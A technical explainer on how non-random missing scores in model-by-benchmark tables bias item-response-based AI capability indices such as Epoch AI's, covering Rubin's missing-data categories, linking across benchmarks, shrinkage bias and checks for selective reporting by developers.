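# Non-random missing scores in model-by-benchmark matrices used to calibrate AI capability

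## Score matrices, item response models and the types of missing data

An AI capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that readers can rank models and follow progress over years. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the mathematics problems of FrontierMath or the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. An index starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark, in which each filled cell holds a score between 0 and 1. Most cells are empty, and the gaps follow a pattern because testers tend to run hard new benchmarks on recent strong models, while older models have scores mainly on older benchmarks. Any method that turns this table into a single scale relies on an assumption about the missing scores, even if the assumption is only that they can be ignored.

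Cost alone keeps score matrices incomplete. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs AI agents on nine benchmarks, reports average costs from $13 per evaluation on its cheapest benchmark to over $450 on its most expensive, the web-browsing test Online Mind2Web. The project did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that test because of an expected cost of about $20,000. For eight benchmarks from the same leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 per agent. A single run of OSWorld, a test of computer use, can cost thousands of dollars per model, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). There is also little reason to pay for runs with predictable results, such as testing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on FrontierMath, where it would score zero.

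As a result, the fill rate, the share of cells that hold a score, is low. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores from release posts, system cards and leaderboards. Their raw pool of 188 models and 316 benchmarks had scores in 4,493 of 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. Merging near-duplicates and dropping rows and columns with few scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of cells filled. A stricter filter raises the fill rate to 47.6% but leaves only 53 models and 53 benchmarks. Popular models on popular benchmarks are still overrepresented in the remaining scores.

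### From school tests to benchmarks

School examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. Pupils sit different versions of a test, and 60% on a hard version may show more skill than 70% on an easy one. Item response theory therefore assigns each pupil an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, and models the chance of a right answer as a function of the difference between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, that chance is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A common extension adds a slope for each item, which psychometricians call discrimination.

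According to *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* (Eggen and Verhelst, 2011), examiners leave cells empty on purpose because pupils lack the time to answer every item and because examiners learn more per answer when they match items to pupils. The different versions of the test then need some items in common to put them on one scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, carried the model over from questions to whole benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

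score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model should score 50%) and α_b is the slope. Take a model of ability 2 and a benchmark of difficulty 3 with slope 1. The bracket gives −1, and σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, so the model should score 27%.

The slope determines how fast scores rise with ability around the halfway point. Epoch AI, where three of the paper's five authors work, gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its current scale. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

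Classical item response theory models individual questions, and some AI researchers do the same. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits a separate model to each of eight benchmarks, with a difficulty and slope for each question, so every AI model gets eight ability estimates. Ho and colleagues instead used average benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no public question-level results. This covers more benchmarks but loses some consistency, because a benchmark split arbitrarily into two halves would count roughly twice in the fit.

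A table of four models and four benchmarks can show how score matrices, item response models and missing data are related. In this example, all slopes are 1, the scores follow the formula exactly, and nobody has run the new benchmarks on the old models.

| Model | Ability C | W (old, D = 0) | X (old, D = 1) | Y (new, D = 3) | Z (new, D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old) | 0 | 50% | 27% | empty | empty |
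| 2 (old) | 1 | 73% | 50% | empty | empty |
| 3 (new) | 2 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 (new) | 3 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 27% |

An analyst would have to work out the abilities and difficulties from the twelve percentages. In the empty corner, the formula gives 5% and 2% for model 1, and 12% and 5% for model 2.

Plain averages are misleading even here. Model 2 averages 62% over its two scores and model 3 averages 50% over its four, although model 3 beats model 2 on both benchmarks that they share. Model 3's average is lower because it also took the harder tests. In the simulations of *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), averages get worse as a larger share of scores is missing and as items differ more in difficulty, and each factor makes the other's effect worse.

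The formula avoids that problem, and it can also compare models with no benchmark in common. Suppose model 4 had been tested only on Y and Z, so that it shared no benchmark with model 1. The logit of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), inverts σ, and with a slope of 1 it equals ability minus difficulty. Model 1 scored 50% on W, so its ability equals W's difficulty. Model 3 scored 88% on W and 27% on Y, so its ability is two units above W's difficulty and one unit below Y's, which makes Y three units harder than W. Model 4 scored 50% on Y, so its ability equals Y's difficulty and is three units above model 1's.

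In this chain, the distance between W and Y depends entirely on model 3's scores. If model 3 had scored 92% on W instead of 88%, the estimated gap between models 1 and 4 would have been 0.45 units larger. Psychometricians call it linking error when two groups are placed wrongly relative to each other because the overlap between them is small or unrepresentative.

### Why the scale needs pinning

Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty in the table changes no score, because the formula contains only the difference C − D. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves every score the same. The data therefore identify only differences among abilities and difficulties, and only up to a choice of unit. They show that model 4 leads model 3 by as much as model 3 leads model 2, but not whether model 4 has an ability of 3 or 13.

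The zero and unit of a capability scale have to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI now makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two values are fixed by definition, they carry no error bars, and the interval for any other model shows how precisely the data place it in relation to that pair. On its index page, Epoch AI warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. It also refits everything jointly when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

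Fixing one zero and one unit is enough only if shared models or benchmarks connect the whole table. If the scores of models 3 and 4 on W and X were deleted, the example would split into two blocks with no model or benchmark in common. An analyst could move the newer models and their benchmarks up or down the scale together by any amount and fit the remaining eight scores equally well. The apparent progress from old to new models would come from the pinning rule or from the estimator's starting assumptions.

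### Epoch AI's index and its uses

Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. These scores filled about 19% of the 6,802 cells in the full table, even after the team had dropped every AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations and the rest from outside sources with differing set-ups.

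The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach on a considerably larger scale. As of December 2026, Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from external leaderboards and 14 from developers' own reports. Before fitting, it rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the best attainable score counts as one. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included, so for 264 models at least 1,056 of the 15,576 cells (about 7%) are filled, though the actual share may be higher. Epoch AI has replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one.

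One use of a common scale is to compare models across generations. FrontierMath cannot separate two weak models that both score zero, and WinoGrande cannot separate two strong models that both get nearly everything right, but a common scale can place all four. In the 2025 fit, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

The other use is to fit a trend to the abilities and extrapolate it. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and extrapolated to about 4.4 units by October 2028. They converted that figure into a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30). A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In the same series, they also found that growth sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Both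 results depend on accurate estimates of the ability gap between old and new models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single ability per model is a simplification. Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image-based GeoBench. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recovered hidden scores best when they used two numbers per model. A missing score can therefore differ from what the model's overall ability predicts, and testers may have known about the difference when they chose which benchmarks to run.

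### Three reasons for an empty cell

The standard terms for missing data go back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Donald Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Let Y be the complete table of scores, made up of the observed part Y_obs and the unobserved part Y_mis. Let R be a table of the same shape, with R_mb = 1 where a cell holds a score and 0 where it is empty. Let X be recorded facts such as release dates, and φ the unknown parameters of the process that fills the cells.

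Scores are missing completely at random if the process that determines which scores are missing does not depend on any score or any property of a model or benchmark: p(R | Y, X, φ) = p(R | φ). They are missing at random if, given the observed scores and properties, the process does not depend on the missing scores: p(R | Y, X, φ) = p(R | Y_obs, X, φ) for every possible Y_mis. If it still depends on the missing scores given the observed data, they are missing not at random. These three categories are usually credited to Rubin, but *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that his 1976 paper does not mention the "completely" category. Rubin's paper instead used the term "observed at random", and the current terms became standard later.

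All three types of missing data can produce the empty corner in the example. The scores are missing completely at random if a tester who has money for only twelve runs picks the four cells to skip by lot and happens to draw that corner, a chance of 1 in 1,820. They are missing at random if the tester runs Y and Z only on models that scored at least 80% on W, because models 1 and 2 scored below that and the scores on W are in the table. Gaps created by a rule based on release date are also missing at random if the analysis includes the dates; an analyst who leaves the dates out needs a further argument to treat the gaps that way. The scores are missing not at random if developers ran Y and Z on all four models and withheld both results wherever the two averaged below 15%. Models 1 and 2 average 3% and 8%, so their scores are missing because they were low.

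The twelve visible scores and R are the same in all of these scenarios, so no calculation on the table can distinguish between them. Doing so requires information about how the testers behaved.

Each of these has a counterpart in school testing. Eggen and Verhelst describe random designs, multistage designs that route a pupil to harder or easier items based on earlier answers, and targeted designs that assign test versions based on background information such as grade level. *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing*, which applies Rubin's concepts to such tests, also covers time limits and omitted answers. These are harder to handle, since a pupil may skip a question because the answer would have been wrong.

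### When the gaps drop out of the likelihood

Let θ stand for the abilities, difficulties, slopes and score noise that the index estimates. Gaps are ignorable, meaning that an analyst can leave R out of the likelihood without biasing the estimates of θ, if the scores are missing at random and φ is distinct from θ. Distinct means that any value of φ can occur with any value of θ, so knowing how testers choose cells would reveal nothing further about abilities or difficulties. The second condition fails if a tester picks models for Y by a private, accurate sense of their ability and the rule contains the abilities themselves, because the choice of cells is then evidence about θ.

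The proof takes three lines. X stays fixed throughout, so it can be left out of the notation. The likelihood of what the analyst sees, the visible scores and the pattern of gaps, averages over everything the unseen scores might have been:

```
L(θ, φ) = ∫ p(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) · p(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, φ) dY_mis
        = p(R | Y_obs, φ) · ∫ p(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) dY_mis
        = p(R | Y_obs, φ) · p(Y_obs | θ)
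```

The second line uses missingness at random: the term for R can move outside the integral because it does not vary with Y_mis. In the third line, integrating over Y_mis leaves only the probability of the visible scores. The factor with R does not contain θ, and distinctness ensures that it does not restrict θ indirectly, so the θ that maximises p(Y_obs | θ) also maximises the whole product. The second line fails in the withholding example because the term for R depends on the hidden scores. That term must stay inside the integral, where it contributes the information that models 1 and 2 averaged below 15%.

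Ignorability protects methods based on the likelihood, but not plain averages. Under the 80% rule the gaps are missing at random, and the average still puts model 2 above model 3. Ignorability also assumes that the S-shaped curve is right, because the curve stands in for the missing scores. In the example every score lies exactly on the curve, so a fit with the slopes held at 1 recovers every ability exactly, even under the withholding rule. In real tables scores depart from the curve, and selection biases the ability estimates when it depends on those departures, for instance when a lucky result is published and an unlucky one is not.

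Seaman and colleagues distinguish "realised" missingness at random, which concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, from "everywhere" missingness at random, which covers every pattern that could have occurred. The realised kind, together with distinctness, is enough for a maximum-likelihood estimate or, if θ and φ have independent priors, a Bayesian posterior. Standard errors and confidence intervals require the everywhere kind, because they describe what would happen if the whole process ran again. Even then, the analyst should compute them from the curvature of the likelihood for the observed data, not from the curvature expected for a complete table.

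Seaman and colleagues add that ignorability, as Rubin uses the term, is a property of the missingness model that the analyst assumes, whether or not that model is true. An index builder can therefore assume a missingness model that meets both conditions for ignorability and still misplace the AI models on the capability scale, if developers in fact withheld their weak results.

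## Finding out why the scores are missing

The score matrix alone cannot show whether developers withheld weak results, but the pattern of the gaps can rule out some explanations. A few quick checks before fitting an index show where to look for other explanations.

### Plotting the gaps

An analyst can start by sorting the rows by model release date and the columns by benchmark release date, then marking every filled cell. If testers mostly run current benchmarks on current models, the marks form a band along the diagonal, with an empty corner for old models on new benchmarks. A column with marks for only one developer's models suggests a reporting habit. Gaps inside the band need another explanation.

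Other sort orders can hide the cause. Zeng and Papailiopoulos plotted their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from most to least covered, which leaves one corner almost empty. Nearly any sparse table would look similar if sorted this way. They found separately that coverage varies with release date, because developers often report scores for new models on different benchmarks than they used for older ones.

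The way they collected the scores also affected which models the table includes. They began with a few recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and gathered scores from the models' official documents. They then added every other model those documents used for comparison, repeated the search for the added models, and filled some of the remaining gaps from leaderboards. An older model therefore got a row mainly if the developer of a later model still chose to compare against it.

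Merging near-duplicates left 181 models and 304 benchmarks, and the fill rate stayed at 7.6%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark, which raised the fill rate to 23.3% by removing 97 models, 171 benchmarks and 1,573 of the 4,177 scores. The denser table contains no new information, and it favours heavily tested models. Plotting the table both before and after such a filter is worthwhile.

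### Checking the overlap

The next step is to count, for each pair of benchmarks, the models that have scores on both. Ho and colleagues published these counts as a grid with benchmarks ordered by release date, which shows where old and new benchmarks share few models. In the example with four models, W and X share four models and every other pair shares two. These counts somewhat overstate the useful overlap, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about a model's capability. If the analyst counts only scores between 10% and 90%, model 4's 95% on W is excluded, and the overlap between W and Y falls from two models to one.

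Real overlaps are also small. In the matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, pairs of benchmarks often share only 5 to 12 models. The largest block with no missing scores contains 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 for seven, and 6 for thirteen.

A table can split into separate pieces even when many of its models share benchmarks. You can check for this by drawing a point for each model and each benchmark, and a line for each filled cell. Starting from any model, you mark its benchmarks, then every model with a score on one of those, and continue until there is nothing new to mark. Any unmarked points belong to a separate piece, so their position on the scale relative to the marked points is not fixed. Repeating the check with each model deleted in turn shows which pieces are connected only through a single model.

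One shared model is not enough to link two groups of benchmarks when the slopes are unknown. Suppose only model 3 connects W and X to Y and Z. Its scores align the two groups at one point on the ability scale, model 3's own ability. But the analyst could double the distances of Y, Z and model 4 from that point, halve the slopes of Y and Z, and predict exactly the same scores. A second shared model with a different ability would rule this out. The earlier calculation worked with a single linking model only because all slopes were 1.

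Software can also fail when data are missing in a complex pattern. In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), the item response package mirt consistently returned no estimates for such data.

### Comparing filled and empty cells

In 1988, the statistician Roderick Little published the standard test of whether data are missing completely at random. The analyst groups rows with the same gaps and compares each group's average scores with averages estimated for the whole table. If the scores are missing completely at random, the groups should differ only by chance. In the example, the models with scores on Y and Z average 92% on W, and the models without them average 62%. In a larger table with the same pattern, Little's test would reject the hypothesis that the scores are missing completely at random.

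That result would be unsurprising for AI benchmarks. The test is also hard to run on a whole score matrix, because it requires an estimate of how every benchmark varies with every other. For 133 benchmarks that means 8,911 variances and covariances, more than three times the number of scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos had. An analyst would have to restrict the test to a few well-covered benchmarks, and a failure to reject there would be little evidence about the rest of the matrix.

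A logistic regression that predicts whether a cell holds a score can help show why scores are missing. Sensible predictors are the time between the benchmark's release and the model's, the developer, the price of a run and the model's ability. Ability should be estimated from other benchmarks, because otherwise a cell's own score would affect the estimate, but only in filled cells. If ability still predicts which cells are filled among models of the same age from the same developer, testers probably chose which models to test partly by ability.

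Developers can differ greatly in which benchmarks they highlight, and an analyst who ignores who developed each model would miss this. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 model announcements. MMMU, a test of questions with images, was the second most popular benchmark among Western developers and the thirtieth among Chinese ones.

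None of these comparisons can separate missing at random from missing not at random. Suppose ten models all score 75% on W, and five of them also have scores on Y, which average 20%. The other five might average 20% on Y too, in which case the gaps are harmless once W is in the analysis. They might also average 5%, because someone withheld the low scores. The visible table is the same in both cases. In symbols, the joint distribution splits into two factors:

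```
p(Y_obs, Y_mis, R) = p(Y_obs, R) · p(Y_mis | Y_obs, R)
```

The data provide evidence about only the first factor, but the two kinds of gap differ in the second, which describes the unseen scores. A statistical model that assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores can appear to tell the two kinds apart, but its answer depends on that assumption.

### Causes of empty cells

The analyst can't tell from the table alone why scores are missing, so they have to ask what testers knew when they decided which models to test on which benchmarks. The same decision can leave scores missing at random or not at random, depending on whether the analysis includes what the testers knew.

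| Cause | Missing at random if | Missing not at random if |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark did not exist yet, and nobody went back to test the old model | the analysis accounts for release dates | testers went back only for models that had done well in private trials |
| The developer withdrew the old model | withdrawal depended on age and developer, and both are in the analysis | the developer withdrew it because of weak results that nobody published |
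| Evaluators put frontier models first | they judged by dates, developers or scores in the table | they judged by early access or unpublished results |
| The run cost too much | the decision depended on recorded prices | they paid only where private trials promised a good score |
| Testers expected a score near zero | they inferred it from scores in the table | they had already seen a poor trial run |
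| The developer published only flattering scores | almost never | the developer saw the score before deciding |
| An inclusion rule depends on the scores | the analyst puts the excluded scores back | the excluded scores stay out of the fit |
| Benchmark authors screened questions against particular models | the discarded questions and the models' answers are in the analysis | the discarded questions are gone |

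Withdrawn models leave gaps even in tables meant to be complete. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) ran 18 frontier models on 61,498 questions and tasks from 35 benchmarks, but 47,521 of the 1,106,964 cells (4.3%) were left empty, partly because some model versions were unavailable. Such gaps are usually harmless if the analysis accounts for the models' age.

Technical faults come closest to being completely random, but it is easy to misclassify other causes as random too. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* includes safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, among the causes of completely random gaps. Refusals do not belong there, because they depend on both the question and the model. The paper also cites safety mechanisms as a reason to simulate scores that are missing not at random, which it does by deleting only wrong answers.

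Evaluators are fairly open about prioritizing frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the team aims for broad coverage but gives priority to models that may be at the frontier. Whether a model is thought to be at the frontier usually depends on published scores and the developer's earlier models, so most scores missing for this reason are probably missing at random in a table that contains those published scores. Omitting models because of cost is often harmless too. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because of the expected cost, a decision that didn't require knowing the model's score.

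Scores that are missing because someone expected a zero are harder to classify from outside. An evaluator might skip FrontierMath for GPT-2 because of what is widely known about GPT-2. A developer might instead try ten problems, see the model fail all of them, and cancel the full run, basing that decision on part of the missing score itself. Both leave the same empty cell, and only the people involved know which happened.

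#### Rules that depend on the scores

Some gaps arise after testing, when the index builder decides which models to keep. Epoch AI, for example, excludes models with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. According to its *Methodology*, models that qualify keep all their scores, including those near 0 or 1. The FAQ describes a looser rule, a minimum of four evaluations.

In the example, the stricter rule would leave only model 3. Model 4 has three scores in the range, because its 95% on W is too high, and models 1 and 2 have two each. Even with the empty corner filled, the rule would exclude the older models, because model 1 would still have two scores in the range and model 2 would have three. The rule therefore tends to exclude models that are very weak or very strong compared with the available benchmarks. Scores near the limits give little information about a model's capability,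 so the rule is reasonable, but the deleted scores are missing because of their values. Epoch AI has those scores, so it could check the effect by refitting without the rule.

Ho and colleagues originally required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, regardless of how high or low those scores were. When they relaxed this requirement, most estimated abilities stayed similar, though more models came out much stronger or weaker than expected. They also left out agents built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, which would have added rows with one unusually good score and few others.

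#### Questions that models helped to select

Screening takes place before the benchmark exists. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from 2025, tried candidate questions on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. This keeps a benchmark difficult for longer, but it treats the models used for screening differently from all others.

Suppose two equally able models each solve 40 of 100 candidate questions, and 15 of the second model's 40 are questions that the first model failed. The authors discard everything the first model solved. On the remaining 60 questions the first model scores 0% and the second scores 25%, although neither is better than the other. (If the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, the difference will be smaller.)

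When a benchmark's creators use models to screen its questions, the rejected questions are missing entirely, so no plot of the score matrix will reveal the problem. The analyst has to read how the creators built the benchmark, find out which models they used, and flag those models' scores.

### When gaps follow release dates

If scores are missing only because of release dates, they are missing at random once the analysis includes those dates. But Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how ability relates to release date. Whether omitting the dates matters depends on how the fitted model treats abilities.

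Epoch AI gives each AI model its own ability, with the same wide, flat prior whatever the model's release date. Here, a release date can affect a score only through ability. Because each ability is a free parameter, adding dates would not change the likelihood, so the analyst can leave them out and still ignore the missing scores.

If the analyst assumes that all abilities come from one bell curve, the fit pulls models with few scores towards the overall average, even if their release dates suggest they are from an older, weaker generation. Leaving out the dates then discards relevant information, and the unseen scores can still help to predict which cells are empty. One remedy is to give each release period its own average.

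Enough earlier scores can do much the same job as the dates. Let T be the model's release date, and suppose that the gaps depend only on T. Then

```
p(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = Σ_T p(R | T) · p(T | Y_obs, Y_mis)
```

If a model's observed scores give a precise estimate of its capability, the missing scores add almost no information about its date. We can then approximate the last term by p(T | Y_obs), so the expression no longer depends on Y_mis. This approximation is poor with only two noisy scores per model, but may be quite good with fifteen.

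Neither remedy protects against a change over time in how overall ability relates to benchmark scores. If developers began training their models on the kinds of task in Y and Z, older models of the same overall ability would do worse on those benchmarks than the curve predicts. The scores would still be missing at random given the dates, but the curve would be wrong in the empty corner of the matrix, where there are no scores to correct it.

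### How selectively do developers report?

Selective publication is the most worrying cause in the table, because the developer has usually seen the score. There is good evidence that developers choose different benchmarks, but much less on whether they choose them based on how their models scored.

Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in just 46.8% of the announcements. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. Developers could be hiding weak results or advertising what each product is for. The study covers only announcements, so a score missing from one may still appear in the model card, the longer technical document that often accompanies a release.

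Developers' scores are hard to check against anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs with a score, 98.2% had been reported by only one party. Reports from developers alone were most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Among pairs reported by more than one party, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Scores also differed by more than the threshold in 94 of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric.

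Comparing two reports of the same score can show that a developer's number is too high, but not that the developer withheld other scores. To investigate withholding, an analyst needs cells that the developer left empty and an outsider later filled. If a model's scores in those cells tend to fall below the fitted curve, and the scores its developer published tend to lie above it, selective publication becomes a plausible explanation. The analyst needs a record of where each score came from to make this comparison.

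Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept such a record, but their paper summarizes it in two different ways. According to the text, roughly half of the scores come from outside the model's own developer, while according to a figure caption, about four in five come from the developer's own materials. These could both be right if the caption also counts scores that developers published for rivals' models, though the caption doesn't specify this. When sources disagreed, the team preferred the release post to a leaderboard, which raises the developers' share. Each score links to its source, so anyone using the matrix can count the sources directly.

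#### A test for gaming and selective reporting

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both practices in the fitted abilities. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they classed one as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever published a score on it. They compared the nine benchmarks that qualified with the ten best-covered others. They estimated abilities separately from each group, placing one benchmark in both groups to fix the scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

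On average, abilities came out 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress, slightly more than the paper's figure of a sixth of a year. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the team split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, with a mean of 0.22, so the difference is not statistically significant.

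This is weak evidence that selective reporting is harmless. With 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect. If the differences from random splits roughly follow a bell curve, the gap would have had to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or around five months of progress, to pass the usual 5% threshold. The test would also largely miss inflation that all models share, because the fit would lower the difficulty estimates for the reported benchmarks and leave the ability estimates unchanged.

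The classification is also a poor measure of selective reporting, because it is based on whether some developer once published a score on a benchmark, not on whether another developer withheld one. Epoch AI itself ran at least three of the nine benchmarks (FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified), so developers could not withhold those results. The test is therefore better evidence about training towards popular benchmarks than about missing scores.

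#### Epoch AI's answer to cherry-picking

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores, and that relying on those scores alone could bias the index. To address this, it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which are published regardless of the outcome. This works well for most of the index, since 45 of the 59 benchmarks come from those two sources.

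The FAQ is less reassuring about the early years. It explains that Epoch AI added older benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty and took their scores from developers' model cards and technical reports. Any cherry-picking is therefore likely to affect the scores that position the older models. Even if evaluators publish every result, they still choose which models to run.

Index builders could make it easier to find out later why scores are missing by saving dated copies of the score matrix, with the source of every score. Long (2026), in *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, constructed a final leaderboard of 1,000 systems that fits two different histories, so nobody could tell from the final table alone which history was right. The time needed to come within 0.05 of the maximum score was 23.03 under one history and 75.13 under the other.

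Repeated snapshots of a leaderboard help more with some questions than with others. Long's *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* studies leaderboards that publish only their top entries. A model fitted to repeated snapshots tracked the best scores over time much more closely than one fitted to the last snapshot alone. It also made the right yes-or-no decision in 219 of 225 cases, but the last-snapshot model did equally well on those decisions in the full comparison.

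## How the gaps distort benchmark difficulties

A benchmark on which a weak model scores 50% is easier than one on which a strong model scores 50%. The estimated difficulty of a benchmark depends on which models took it and how accurately the analyst has estimated those models' abilities. Gaps in the score matrix can distort difficulties in three ways. The analyst may assume that groups of weak and strong models have the same average ability, which makes hard benchmarks look too easy. Developers may leave out low scores, which has the same effect. And if a benchmark has only scores near zero, they barely constrain its difficulty, and the estimate is probably too high.

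### Assuming one average ability

Suppose weak models, with abilities centred on −1, have taken only an easy benchmark of difficulty −1, while strong models, centred on +1, have taken only a hard benchmark of difficulty +1. All slopes are 1, so each group averages 50%. An analyst who assumes all the models come from one population with an average ability of 0 will conclude that both benchmarks have difficulty 0. The estimates therefore miss both the two-unit gap in difficulty and the gap in ability between the two groups of models.

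This table consists of two separate pieces, and only the assumption of a shared average sets the distance between them, which it sets to zero. Eggen and Verhelst cite a 1989 result by Glas that an analyst can estimate difficulties without any common items by assuming one ability distribution for everyone. The analyst would get definite numbers with ordinary-looking standard errors, and the software may give no warning.

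The assumption comes from school testing, where the usual method is marginal maximum likelihood. It treats pupils' abilities as random draws from a distribution, typically a bell curve, and averages over that distribution instead of estimating each pupil's ability. This works well if the groups of pupils who took different versions of a test are equally able on average, but the models tested on old benchmarks and those tested on new ones usually differ in average ability.

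#### How much common benchmarks restore

Now suppose that every model also takes a third benchmark, of difficulty 0. A typical weak model scores 27% on it and a typical strong one 73%, which are logits of −1 and +1. The estimated average for the weak models becomes a compromise between −1, which their scores on the common benchmark suggest, and 0, which the analyst assumed. Let s² be the variance of the logits around the curve, τ² the assumed variance of abilities, and k the number of common benchmarks that each model takes. Then

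```
share of the gap recovered = k / (k + s²/τ²)
```

The easy benchmark adds nothing to this, because only weak models took it and the fit can adjust its difficulty to match whatever average it assigns them. With s² = τ² and one common benchmark, the share is one half, so the weak models end up at −0.5 and the strong ones at +0.5, and the gap shrinks from two units to one. The estimated difficulties of the benchmarks that only one group took shift with that group, since each group still scores 50% on its own benchmark. With four common benchmarks, the gap would be 1.6.

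A penalty that pulls estimates towards zero has the same effect. If an analyst fits the logits by least squares and adds a penalty of λ times each squared ability, the share becomes k/(k + λ), as it would if the analyst had assumed a bell curve with variance s²/λ. Ho and colleagues used a squared penalty of strength 0.1 in their original fit. Such a penalty most affects models and benchmarks with few informative scores, including many of the newest. Epoch AI's current index has much less of this problem because its wide, flat priors pull abilities together only weakly.

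Shared benchmarks help much more when scores on them are in the middle of the range. An error of 10 points in a score near 50% is about 0.4 logits. If abilities have a variance of 1, one such benchmark recovers 86% of the gap. Near the top of the scale, an error of only 3 points in a score of 97% is about one logit, and one benchmark recovers only about half the gap. An old benchmark that all recent models nearly ace therefore links models weakly, even if many of them have taken it.

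#### The size of the error in school tests

Eggen and Verhelst measured this bias in a simulation. They drew 1,000 pupils from a bell curve centred on −1 and another 1,000 from one centred on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The test had nine items. The weaker group took the first six and the stronger group the last six, so both groups took the middle three, which all had difficulty 0. Eggen and Verhelst then estimated the difficulties twice, first assuming one ability distribution for everyone and then allowing one for each group. The results for the six items that only one group took were:

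| Group that took the item | True difficulty | Estimate with one distribution | Estimate with two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | −2.0 | −1.52 | −1.98 |
| Weaker | −1.0 | −0.42 | −0.94 |
| Weaker | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Stronger | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Stronger | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Stronger | 2.0 | 1.48 | 2.00 |

With one ability distribution, all six estimates are about half a unit too close to the middle, or six to eight standard errors. Two items whose true difficulties differ by a full unit get the same estimate. The bias disappears with two distributions, and also with conditional maximum likelihood, which makes no assumption about how abilities are distributed.

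The formula above predicts this result quite well. A single right-or-wrong answer is a noisy measurement. For a pupil one unit away from an item's difficulty, the measurement's variance on the logit scale is about 1/(0.73 × 0.27), or 5.1. The fitted distribution had a variance of 1.67, so three common items should recover 3/(3 + 5.1/1.67), or 50%, of each group's distance from the middle. That would leave an error of 0.50, compared with an average error of 0.53 in the table.

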